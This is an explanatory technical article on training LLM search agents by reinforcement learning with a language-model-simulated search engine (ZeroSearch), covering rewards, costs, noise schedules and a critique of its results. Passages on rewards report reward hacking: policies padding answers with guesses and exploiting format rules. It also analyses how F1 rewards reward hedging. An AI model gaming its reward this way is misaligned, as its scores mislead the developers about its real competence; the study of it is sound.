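# Training search agents on search engines simulated by language models

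## Search agents and the environments they are trained in

A search agent is a language model that writes queries to a search engine, reads the results and then answers a question. Searching gives the model information that its training data lacks. Developers can get some of this behaviour through instructions alone, but since 2025 many have trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts thousands of questions and the training program strengthens whatever led to right answers. Each attempt needs search results. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had a second language model write all the search results during training, and connected the agent to Google only for testing.

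### The search loop

Much of this work builds on the loop described in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). A short prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information, and to put any query between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. The model chooses when to search and what to search for.

A program monitors the text as the model produces it and pauses the model when the marker that closes a query appears. The program sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model then continues writing with those passages in its context. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions, which Jin and colleagues set at four. If the model stops with neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink, and this also counts as an action.

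One of Jin and colleagues' examples asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The trained agent searched for the fragrance and got a passage naming Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and got a biography that gives McComb, Mississippi. It already had everything it needed, but it searched for McComb before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as the agent verifying its conclusion. The agent's reasoning just before that search looks more like confusion, because it named McComb, Mississippi, and then wrote that it must find out which city and state that is. A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning without search, attributed the perfume to Beyoncé and answered Houston.

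### Learning from the final answer

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a question, from the first reasoning step to the final answer. When the rollout ends, a program compares the answer with a stored correct one and produces a number, the *reward*. Search-R1 bases the reward only on the answer and gives no credit for a well-chosen query or a useful passage. An update then adjusts the policy's weights to make the text of high-reward rollouts more likely.

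How much likelier depends on what counts as a good reward for that question. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), settles this by having the policy attempt the same question several times. It scores each rollout *i* by its distance from the group's average:

advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of five attempts are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The update raises the probability of the words in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all five attempts are right, or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the default in Search-R1, trains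 a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of using the group average. Both algorithms limit how much a single update can change the policy.

This way of assigning credit doesn't distinguish useful steps from needless ones. In the Curious rollout, the needless third search would be rewarded along with the two that found the answer. Several groups have tried to reward individual steps, with mixed success. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared three such methods with Search-R1's plain outcome reward under matched conditions, and the outcome reward had the best average in three of five settings.

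With search, a rollout contains passages that the policy did not write, and an ordinary update would train the policy to produce them. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text, leaving it out of the update calculation. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% across seven question sets with this masking and 34.3% without it. On the same sets, a model that retrieved passages once before answering averaged 30.4%, and the best model trained by reinforcement learning without search averaged 27.6%.

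### Scoring answers and counting hops

Those percentages are *exact match* scores. An answer scores 1 if it is identical to an accepted answer after minor tidying, such as ignoring capital letters, and 0 otherwise. For the Curious question, "McComb, Mississippi" scores 1 and "McComb" scores 0.

*Word-overlap F1* gives partial credit. Sun and colleagues compute it as

F1 = 2 × IN / (PN + RN)

where IN is the number of words that the answer shares with the correct one, PN the number of words in the answer and RN the number in the correct one. "McComb" shares one word with a two-word correct answer, so it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. Padding lowers the score: a twenty-word answer containing both correct words gets 4/22, about 0.18. The measure has its own weakness, since "Jackson, Mississippi" is simply wrong and still scores 0.5.

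ZeroSearch uses F1 as the reward in training and exact match for its test results. Sun and colleagues explain that when exact match was the reward, the policy drifted towards very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Strict exact match gives such answers a score of zero, so the explanation makes sense only if the check used in training was looser.

Questions also differ in their number of *hops*, the facts an agent must find in sequence because it needs each one to look up the next. "Who came second in the 2018 Tour de France?" is a single-hop question, because one good query can answer it. The Curious question has two hops, because the agent must learn whose birthplace it is looking for before it can search for the birthplace. The usual single-hop test sets are Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA, and the usual multi-hop ones are HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA,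 MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Multi-hop sets tend to be harder. For example, the Search-R1 model that got 63.8% on TriviaQA got 19.6% on MuSiQue.

Agents now take many more than four actions in a search. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identified an author from six biographical clues in 140 steps, including 35 searches and 47 page visits. It ruled out more than 20 candidates before it found the right one by searching for the oddest clue, a childhood nightmare about a wolf.

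### Three sources of search results

During training, the search results the program pastes into a rollout can come from a live web search engine, a stored collection of documents, or another language model.

| Source | What fixes the content of a result | Cost | Same query, same results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live search | The web and the provider's ranking at that moment | A fee per query | Not reliably, unless the developer stores earlier results |
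| Local retrieval | The stored collection and the program that searches it | Hardware and preparation | Yes, while both stay unchanged |
| Simulated search engine | A language model's weights, its prompt and chance | Computing time on graphics processors (GPUs) | Not reliably |

*DeepResearcher* (2025) is an early example of training on live search, with one tool that queries Google and another that opens pages from the results. An agent trained this way practises on the same kind of material that it will meet in use, but that material is not stable. Web pages appear, change and vanish, and the search provider can alter its ranking without notice (*When Search Agents Should Ask*, 2026). For *DR Tulu* (2025), researchers sent 100 queries to Google twice. The results differed noticeably even when the two calls were nearly simultaneous, and they differed more when the calls were a week apart.

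Search results change a lot over longer periods. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports web searches for the same TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions about three months apart. The average overlap between the old and new top three pages, ignoring rank, was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, on a scale where two lists that share two of their three pages score 0.5. Different pages are not necessarily worse evidence. The study tested a system for judging answers, and error limits calibrated on the old results still held on the new ones.

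The more immediate problem for training is that luck affects the comparison between rollouts. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the same Alibaba lab as ZeroSearch, says live search services can be slow, fail or return inconsistent results, which leaves developers unable to tell a weak policy from an unstable environment. A partial remedy is to store results and reuse them when the same query recurs, though this doesn't help if the wording changes slightly. Tongyi's developers do this, and the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the same practice, adopted to control cost.

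Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- Sun and colleagues put about 64,000 Google queries at $586.70. Their run has 64 questions per step, 5 rollouts per question and 200 steps, which comes to 64,000 rollouts, so the figure allows only one search per rollout.
- Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, assume 30,000 questions, 8 rollouts each and 3 searches per rollout. That makes 720,000 queries and, by their estimate, more than $500 for one pass through the questions.
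- Qu and colleagues counted 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page visits in one full training run, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 at commercial prices.

The first estimate works out to about $9 per thousand queries and the second to about 70 cents, so the cost depends as much on the provider as on the number of searches. A well-funded laboratory could easily afford the smaller runs, but the cost becomes a serious constraint for long searches or for anyone who needs to repeat an experiment many times.

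**Local retrieval.** During training, Search-R1 searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, using a retrieval program called E5, instead of the live web. Local retrieval has no fee per query, gives repeatable results and is fast. Qu and colleagues report about 0.15 seconds per local query, against roughly 1.5 seconds for a commercial service. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which covers an agent that handles images as well as text, training on a local collection was 13.1 times faster than training on live Google results, but the agent trained on live results was 1.88 percentage points more accurate.

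Documents missing from a fixed collection also stay missing throughout training. Zhao and colleagues checked the 2018 Wikipedia copy against the supporting documents that three multi-hop datasets list for their questions, and found 295,331 of them missing. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 lacked evidence that the agent could retrieve. A group of rollouts that all fail produces no update, but the policy sometimes answered these questions correctly anyway, probably from memory. For 866 questions, some rollouts succeeded and others failed, so the update rewarded lucky recall as if it were good searching. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training algorithms under study.

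In a **simulated search engine**, a language model receives the query and writes text in the form of search results, without looking anything up. The results depend on what the model learned in training, on the instructions in its prompt and on chance, since language models normally choose each word by a weighted random draw. Developers can turn the randomness down to zero, but *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) notes, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, that even this does not guarantee identical output. Storing earlier results would help make them repeatable, as it does with live search.

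Running a simulated search engine requires GPU time. Sun and colleagues estimate that this costs $17.70 for 64,000 queries with a 3-billion-parameter simulator and $70.80 with a 14-billion-parameter one, while the same queries cost $586.70 with Google.

Language models also simulate websites, software tools and human users. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey these simulators, which they call text world models, in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*. They describe a recurring failure in which the agent reaches situations that the simulator's training did not cover, and the simulator's responses drift from those of any real environment. A search engine that retrieves from a stored collection does not invent documents, though the collection may be missing some.

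### Two meanings of "simulated"

Researchers use the word "simulated" both for local retrieval and for results that a language model writes. Zhang and colleagues discuss Search-R1's copy of Wikipedia and ZeroSearch's language model under the single heading "Simulated search environments". The "simulated environment" in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* is a set of local search tools over a 2024 Wikipedia database, with no generated results. Qu and colleagues class ZeroSearch as a simulated system and their own as a local one, yet they also write that they "simulate" a search environment, by which they mean a store of about 32 million real web pages. In practice, a system is doing local retrieval if the text that reaches the agent existed before the query did. Evidence about the accuracy of such a system is of little use in judging a simulator that writes new results for each query.

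### The two problems ZeroSearch set out to solve

Sun and colleagues argue for replacing live search because of its fees and the uneven quality of the documents it returns. Search-R1's local set-up did not incur these fees, but they argue that a static body of text such as Wikipedia fails to capture the complexity of searching the real web.

Sun and colleagues argue that poor search results early in training can keep the policy from learning the task at all, while results that are too good later on leave it with little to learn. There is some independent evidence that unhelpful text does harm. When Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages per search, the average score rose from 37.5% with one passage to 43.1% with three, then fell to 40.0% with five, and they suspect that the extra passages were often irrelevant. But an agent that will work on the live web has to cope with bad results.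 Sun and colleagues therefore kept bad results in training and sought to control how often, and at what stage, the agent met them, which they could not do with a commercial search engine.

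## How ZeroSearch turns a language model into a search engine

A language model has been trained on much of the text that a search engine would find, so it can often write a plausible result for a query without looking anything up. Sun and colleagues argue that the main difference between such a model and a real search engine is the style of the text. Instructing a model to produce search results was often not enough to remove this difference, so they first fine-tuned the simulator (trained it further on real examples) and then froze it while the search agent learned to use it.

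### Learning to write like Google

To collect the examples, Sun and colleagues prompted a language model to answer questions with a real search engine, searching repeatedly until it reached an answer. They kept each query with the documents it returned. A language model then judged each document separately on whether it contained enough information to answer the query. Documents that did were labeled "useful" and the rest "noisy".

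ZeroSearch fine-tunes three models from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on these examples. Each model receives a prompt and learns to reproduce the documents that the real search engine returned. ZeroSearch therefore needs some real searches, but only at this stage, and one finished simulator can be reused for many training runs.

The developers published their examples as the *SimulationTuning dataset*, which shows what the simulator learned to imitate. Most results are no longer than 30 words, and many break off in mid-sentence, as Google's previews do. Some contain fragments of web addresses or stray hyphens from scanned pages. A model that writes in complete, tidy sentences would not produce text like this unprompted.

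The judge assessed documents one at a time, but each example in the published dataset has a single label for a set of five, and Sun and colleagues don't explain how they derived that label from the individual judgments. A set labeled "useful" can contain a lot of junk. In the set for the query "20th prime minister of canada", two results identify Jean Chrétien as the 20th prime minister, and another is only the caption of a photograph posted by Doug Ford. The simulator therefore learns to write a results page of mixed quality, which is closer to real search than five perfect answers would be.

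The label also depends on the query, which may cover only part of the question. One question in the dataset asks whether Alex Proyas or Doug Liman is the Australian director. The query was "Doug Liman nationality", and the results describe Liman as American without mentioning Proyas. They are labeled useful, which is reasonable because the agent can infer by elimination that Proyas is the Australian.

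Some other labels look wrong:

- For the query "presidents born in 1911", all five results name Ronald Reagan, who is also the answer to the full question. The label is "noisy".
- One question asks whose defeat Beethoven's song "Germania" celebrated. None of the five results mentions Napoleon, and one is an invitation to download the sheet music. The label is "useful", perhaps because the query was just the title and the composer's name, which gave the judge little to check.
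- For a query about when Tupac Shakur wrote "The Rose That Grew from Concrete", one result gives 1999, the year the book came out. The stored answer is between 1989 and 1991. The label is "useful", and it may follow the judge's rule correctly, because the rule asks whether a document is sufficient to answer the query and doesn't ask whether it is true.

A few examples can't show how common such errors are, and Sun and colleagues report no error rate. Each error blurs the distinction that the simulator is supposed to learn.

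Old questions cause a different kind of noise. The stored answer to "When is the next fifty shades coming out?" is February 9, 2018, but the developers evidently gathered their results around 2025, when Google returned pages about viewing order and rumours of a fourth film. The stored answer to a question about the new Honda Civic's release is "mid-2017", but the results advertise the 2025 model. Both sets of results are labelled "noisy", although they were reasonable when they were gathered.

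A second collection, the *SimulationTuning wiki dataset*, serves the same purpose but uses Wikipedia passages. Its prompts still specify about 30 words per document, but the passages are around 100 words long and most begin with an article title. A simulator trained on these examples will presumably copy their form and write long passages, whatever length the prompt specifies.

### The simulator's prompt

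During the agent's training, a program fills in the same short template for every search. The template prompts the model to act as the Google search engine and return five documents of about 30 words each. The word "useful" or "noisy" appears in three places, and changing it is enough to switch between good and bad results. The template also includes the agent's query, the question the agent is trying to answer, and the correct answer.

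In one of the published fine-tuning examples, the question is about the original nickname of the type of plane used in KLM Flight 861, and the answer is "Jumbo Jet". The query is "Boeing 747-200 original nickname", and the label is "useful". Three of the five results give the nickname, the fourth describes the history of one particular aircraft, and the fifth is about a different aircraft.

Sun and colleagues say they include the question and answer in the prompt to extend the simulator's knowledge. A model with 3 billion parameters has never learned, or can't reliably recall, many of the facts needed to answer the training questions. If the answer is in the prompt, the simulator can write a document that contains it. This requires no extra data, because the developer already needs a stored answer to every training question to compute the reward.

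However, the prompt helps with some queries more than others, because it contains the answer to the whole question but none of the facts that lead up to it. If the agent had first searched for the type of plane used on Flight 861, the answer "Jumbo Jet" in the prompt would have been a strong hint. But for most two-hop questions, the final answer reveals little about the intermediate one, so the simulator must rely on what it learned in training or make up the missing fact. The simulator can also reveal the final answer in response to a query that should not have returned it, a fault known as *answer leakage*.

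Sun and colleagues print sample output from their 14-billion-parameter simulator for a question about the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*. When the prompt contains the word "useful", three of the five results name the sequel, *The Angel of Darkness*. When it contains "noisy", the results cover the television adaptation, the plot and an interview with Carr, but none names the sequel. These noisy results are on topic but don't answer the question, much like the results of an unsuccessful search. In this example, the two labels worked as intended despite the errors in the training examples.

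### What the training maximises

The agent's training has a standard objective from reinforcement learning, with the simulator added:

maximise E[ *r*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*, *y*) ] − β · D<sub>KL</sub>[ π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*; π<sub>ψ</sub>) ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*; π<sub>ψ</sub>) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is a question from the training set *D*, which combines the training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA.
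- *y* is a rollout, including the documents that the agent received along the way.
- π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy, and θ stands for its weights, the only quantities that training changes.
- π<sub>ψ</sub> is the simulator. Its weights, ψ, stay fixed throughout.
- *r*<sub>φ</sub> is the reward. The subscript φ often denotes the weights of a trained scoring model, but here the reward is a fixed formula.
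- E is the average over questions drawn from *D* and over the rollouts that the policy produces when it searches with π<sub>ψ</sub>.
- π<sub>ref</sub> is a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before training.
- D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward.

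The divergence is the average of log(π<sub>θ</sub> / π<sub>ref</sub>) over the policy's own rollouts. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, that word contributes log 2, or about 0.69. This penalty makes the policy less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well.

The first term rewards good answers that the agent produces using the simulated search engine. The formula doesn't include real search, so any improvement when the agent searches with Google has to come from the simulator's resemblance to Google.

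Sun and colleagues tried optimizing this objective with GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE. REINFORCE, their default, is an older and simpler method that weights each update by the reward the rollout earned. With REINFORCE, as with GRPO, they had the policy attempt each question five times.

### Leaving the documents out of the update

A rollout contains text from both the policy and the simulator, and Sun and colleagues mask the simulator's text from the update. They explain that the policy doesn't control this text, so training on it can make learning unstable. Jin and colleagues did the same with retrieved passages in Search-R1.

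The objective itself leads to the same conclusion. The probability of a whole rollout is a product of two parts:

P(*y* | *x*) = (π<sub>θ</sub>'s probabilities for the words it wrote) × (π<sub>ψ</sub>'s probabilities for the words in the documents)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With the text so far held fixed, a small change to θ changes the first part of the sum but not the second, because the simulator's probabilities depend only on ψ and its prompt. The document words therefore do not contribute to the correct update. They also cancel out of the divergence term, since the same simulator writes them whether the policy or the reference model is searching.

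If the training program doesn't mask the search results, the policy spends part of its training learning to imitate them, even though the simulator is what produces them.

To test the mask, Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with and without it. The average score across seven question sets was 36.07% with masking and 34.53% without. They call this decline significant, but it is only about 1.5 points, and the scores on MuSiQue and Bamboogle were the same with and without masking. They have also published averages of 35.26% with masking and 30.14% without for the same comparison, a gap more than three times as large. Masking scored higher in both cases, as expected from the mathematics, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

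### Making the results worse over time

The template's switch lets the developer decide how often the agent meets bad results. Sun and colleagues start with mostly good ones and then make bad ones more frequent. The probability of noisy documents at training step *i* is

*p*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>s</sub> + (*b*<sup>i/m</sup> − 1) / (*b* − 1) × (*p*<sub>e</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>s</sub> is the probability at the start, *p*<sub>e</sub> the probability at the end, *m* the total number of steps and *b* a number that controls the shape of the curve, 4 by default. Halfway through training, *b*<sup>i/m</sup> is the square root of 4, so the fraction is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or one third. The noise probability has then moved a third of the way from *p*<sub>s</sub> to *p*<sub>e</sub>, which is 0.25 when *p*<sub>s</sub> = 0 and *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.75.

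The start and end values differ from one policy model to another. In a run of 200 steps, they produce these probabilities:

| Policy model | Start | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

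Most of the increase in noise comes late in training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the noise rises by 10 percentage points in the first quarter and by 29 in the last. Training never becomes especially hard for the smaller Qwen model, since even at the end three in four searches use the "useful" prompt. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they chose these values.

ZeroSearch compares the rising noise schedule with training at a constant noise probability of 0.5. The rising schedule had the higher average score for both models tested, with 34.47% against 32.59% for Qwen-2.5-3B and 36.07% against 34.84% for LLaMA-3.2-3B. ZeroSearch attributes this to the progression from easy to hard, but the two conditions also differ in the total amount of noise. On the rising schedule, the Qwen model received noisy documents in about 10% of its searches, against 50% in the comparison run, so it may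 have done better because it received more good results. A cleaner test would use the same mixture of noise levels in a shuffled order. The noise levels were somewhat closer for LLaMA, at about 35% against 50%, and there constant noise gave better results on three of the seven question sets.

The schedule also brings back some of the randomness that makes live search awkward for training. If the program draws "useful" or "noisy" afresh for every search, as the description suggests, then two attempts at the same question can send the same query and get results of very different quality. By the end of the 7-billion-parameter run, an agent that searches twice has only a 1 in 16 chance of getting the "useful" prompt both times. An attempt can then fail because of a bad draw and score lower than another that searched no better. But here the developer knows the odds of a bad draw and can change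 them.

### The reward and the overlong answers

The reward is the word-overlap F1 between the agent's final answer and the stored one. Sun and colleagues add no reward for following the required format, because their policy consistently followed it without one. By contrast, ReSearch, a similar search agent, earns 0.1 for an answer that follows the format but shares no words with the correct one, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). *R1-Searcher* (2025) imposed strict format rules and had to refine them repeatedly, because the policy learned to collect the reward without producing reasonable solutions.

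Exploiting a reward this way is called reward hacking. Sun and colleagues use the term for the overlong answers that led them to replace exact match with F1, but they report no figures or sample answers from those preliminary experiments.

Strict exact match prevents this trick because it marks an answer wrong if any extra word remains after tidying, even if that word is true. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines the exact-match reward used to train search agents this way, and Sun and colleagues apply the same rule in their tests.

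The table compares three scoring rules for a question whose stored answer is "London, England". The middle rule accepts any answer that contains the correct one.

| Agent's answer | Exact match | Contains the correct answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| london england | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| London | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| London, England, United Kingdom | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| He was born in London, England | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
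| London, England or Nice, France | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |

Only the middle rule, which researchers call *cover exact match*, favours long answers, since adding words can never lower the score. The most likely explanation for the behaviour is that the reward program in the preliminary experiments used a similar rule under the name exact match. Borrowing the reward from Search-R1 would not explain it, because *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* describes that reward as strict, giving 0 to any answer that isn't exactly right.

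A comparison in *R1-Searcher* also counts against the strict reading. Training with exact match led to shorter responses and worse test performance than training with cover exact match or F1. The shorter responses are the opposite of what Sun and colleagues observed, but the evidence is indirect because a response can include the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer.

Under strict exact match, answers might grow longer by chance. On a question that the policy always gets wrong, short and long answers both score 0, so the reward neither discourages nor encourages length. But the policy would lose reward as soon as it began giving long answers to questions it could otherwise get right.

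Switching to F1 weakens the incentive to list several guesses without removing it. Suppose the agent has two candidate answers of equal length with no words in common. It gives the first a probability *p* of being right and the second a lower probability *q*. Answering with the first alone earns *p* on average. Listing both earns 2/3 whenever either is right, because the answer is then twice as long as it should be, so the average is (2/3)(*p* + *q*). Listing both pays better when

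(2/3)(*p* + *q*) > *p*, which simplifies to *q* > *p*/2.

An agent that is 50% sure of one city and 40% sure of another therefore earns an average reward of 0.60 in training if it names both, compared with 0.50 if it names only the likelier one. In the final tests, which use strict exact match, naming both would score zero. Sun and colleagues don't report that their agents hedge like this, and their printed examples end in short, single answers.

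### The Clara Novello example

Sun and colleagues show a complete rollout for the question "What is the place of birth of Clara Novello's father?" The model must first identify the father of Novello, a nineteenth-century English soprano, and then find his birthplace.

The agent first searched for almost the whole question at once, and the results were poor. The first was a passage from Novello's reminiscences about visiting Goethe's house. The second was about the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who was born in Edinburgh. The next two were a description of a book of biographical profiles and a library's notice about reusing its documents. In the last, the narrator recalls being introduced to Coleridge as the eldest daughter of the musician Vincent Novello.

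The agent noted that none of the results gave the birthplace. It inferred that Clara's father was Vincent Novello and decided to search for his birthplace. The inference was correct, but the passage doesn't mention Clara, so the agent must have relied on the shared surname or on something it already knew.

The second search returned much better results. Four of the five said Vincent Novello was born in London, and two of those gave the address as 240 Oxford Street. The fifth was about Vincent Novello Leigh Hunt, born in Genoa, whom a careless reader could have confused with Novello. The agent answered "London, England", which matches the stored answer.

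The example is hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues don't label the documents as real or simulated. They say that all their agents used Google during testing, and they present samples of simulated documents separately, which suggests that these came from Google. The text also has features of real web pages, including a page number at the start of the memoir passage and the word "introduced" split by a hyphen. But the simulator was trained on snippets with such flaws. In the *SimulationTuning dataset*, for instance, a result about the Dodgers contains "Brook- lyn". Style alone therefore can't settle the question, but Google is the better guess because the first set of results contains specific and largely irrelevant details.

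In this rollout, the agent got mostly useless results, recognised that the answer was missing, and used the one helpful fragment to write a better query. If the documents are real, this is one example of what the noise schedule is meant to train the agent to do. If they are simulated, the rollout shows only that the agent can do this with the kind of bad results it was trained on.

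## How ZeroSearch agents compare with agents trained on real search

In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested whether an agent trained only on simulated search results could answer questions using Google. On average it did slightly better than an agent trained on real search, but the lead was narrow enough that chance could explain much of it. The models tested had 3 or 7 billion parameters, which was small even then.

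### The main experiment

Sun and colleagues trained the *base* and *instruct* versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. A base version has only been trained to continue text, while an instruct version has also been trained to follow instructions. They trained all six on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with search results written by the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator. In the test, every agent searched Google to answer questions from the seven usual sets, five of which were not used in training.

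Sun and colleagues mainly compared ZeroSearch with Search-R1. Jin and colleagues trained the original Search-R1 to search a copy of Wikipedia, but Sun and colleagues trained their own versions with a real search engine. The table gives the average exact-match scores. The last column, which Sun and colleagues did not provide, gives an estimate of how much the choice of test questions could have shifted each gap in scores.

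| Model trained | ZeroSearch | Search-R1, real search | Gap | Estimated standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 40.93 | 39.51 | 1.42 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B instruct | 39.08 | 38.17 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B base | 34.47 | 32.81 | 1.66 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B instruct | 31.70 | 28.13 | 3.57 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B base | 36.07 | 34.21 | 1.86 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B instruct | 30.98 | 30.48 | 0.50 | 1.4 |

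ZeroSearch agents and agents trained on real search both scored far higher than the alternatives. With Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning without search scored 27.17 at best, and retrieving documents once before answering scored 25.51.

ZeroSearch has a higher average score than Search-R1 with all six models, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it consistently outperforms the other methods. But when the six models are compared on each of the seven question sets, ZeroSearch scored higher in 33 of the 42 comparisons and Search-R1 in the other 9. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, Search-R1 was ahead on Natural Questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

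The largest gap, 3.57 points, is for Qwen-2.5-3B instruct and comes mostly from the PopQA dataset, where the ZeroSearch version scored 44.8 and the Search-R1 version 26.0. All the other search agents that Sun and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning scored at least 39 on PopQA, so something probably went wrong in that Search-R1 run. On the other six datasets, the gap for this model averages 1.0 point.

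### How firm the lead is

The scores suggest how many questions each test contained. On six of the seven sets, every score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which fits 500 questions worth 0.2 points each. On Bamboogle, the agents trained by reinforcement learning have scores in multiples of about 1.39 points, which fits 72 questions. The methods that use only prompting have Bamboogle scores in multiples of 0.8, which fits the full set of 125 questions. The trained and untrained methods therefore seem to have been tested on different versions of Bamboogle.

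The uncertainty from a limited number of questions follows from a standard formula. If an agent's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, then

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 43% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points, and a score of 33% on 72 questions has a standard error of 5.6 points. Each agent's average over the seven sets has a standard error of about 1 point. The difference between two agents' averages has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points, if their errors are independent.

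The two agents' results probably aren't independent, because both presumably answered the same questions and would tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall to about 1 point. Either way, only the gap for Qwen-2.5-3B instruct exceeds twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, and that gap is the one that depends on PopQA.

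Bamboogle contributes a lot of this uncertainty because it has only 72 questions but counts as much as any other set. One Bamboogle question moves the overall average by 0.2 points, seven times as much as a question from another set. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, ZeroSearch answered 24 Bamboogle questions correctly and Search-R1 answered 22. That difference accounts for 0.4 points of the 1.42-point gap in their overall averages.

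Randomness in training adds to the uncertainty, because two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can produce agents of different quality. Sun and colleagues give one score per agent, without repeated runs or error bars. They have published two averages for the masked LLaMA agent, 36.07 and 35.26, which differ by 0.8 points, although the test questions may also have changed between them.

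Sun and colleagues also use some runs more than once. The average of 34.47 for Qwen-2.5-3B base appears, with the same seven scores, in the main results and in their comparisons of simulators, training algorithms and noise schedules. If that run scored high by chance, ZeroSearch's default settings look better than they should in all four places.

All six gaps favour ZeroSearch. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all six favouring the same method would be 1 in 32. But the comparisons aren't independent, because they share test questions, and they may also share a bias. Sun and colleagues set the start and end levels of noise separately for each of the three models, and training on real search has no equivalent setting. If they chose those levels by looking at test scores, the choice would have favoured ZeroSearch in all six comparisons.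 The results are good evidence that the simulator was about as useful as Google for training these models, but only weak evidence that it was better.

### Larger simulators and the noise schedule

Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B base with six different simulators. Three received only instructions, and three had been fine-tuned on real search results.

| Simulator size | Instructions only | Fine-tuned | Estimated GPU cost |
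|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.44 | 30.47 | $17.70 |
| 7 billion | 31.39 | 33.53 | $35.40 |
| 14 billion | 31.50 | 34.47 | $70.80 |

Training with Google gave 32.81. This is the Search-R1 run from the main results, so it doesn't add an independent comparison. Only the two larger fine-tuned simulators beat it, the 7-billion-parameter one by 0.7 points. Neighbouring scores in the table are too close to rank reliably, but scores rise with simulator size in both columns, and fine-tuning helps at every size.

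The untrained policy scored 8.82, so even the worst simulator produced 86% of the improvement that Google did. Some of that improvement has little to do with searching. The instruct version of the same model scored 15.00 when it answered from memory, which suggests that the untrained base model failed to use the search format or to give a short answer. Reinforcement learning without search raised the base model's score to 18.54.

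In a follow-up to Search-R1, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added a small reward for correct formatting when training the same base model on Wikipedia. With PPO, this raised the model's average score from 30.3 to 38.9 and its Bamboogle score from 8.8 to 32.3. The instruct version, which was already better at following instructions, gained only 0.9 points on average. The base model's average gain is about five times ZeroSearch's lead over Google, so an agent's final score can depend much more on details like the format reward than on which of the two search engines it trained with.

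ZeroSearch's lead also depends on the noise schedule. With constant noise, Qwen-2.5-3B base scored 32.59, 0.2 points behind the agent trained on Google, so the whole lead disappears. LLaMA-3.2-3B base scored 34.84 with constant noise, still 0.6 points above the Google-trained agent's 34.21, and the schedule accounts for about two thirds of the lead.

These fractions are rough because every difference involved could be due to chance. Still, they give little reason to think that generated text is better training material than real text. If the simulator has an advantage, it more likely comes from control over the quality of the results. Unlike Google, the simulator is also given the correct answer in its prompt.

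A developer could test this by mixing irrelevant pages into Google's results and increasing their share on the same schedule. If the agent then matched ZeroSearch, the schedule would be the cause.

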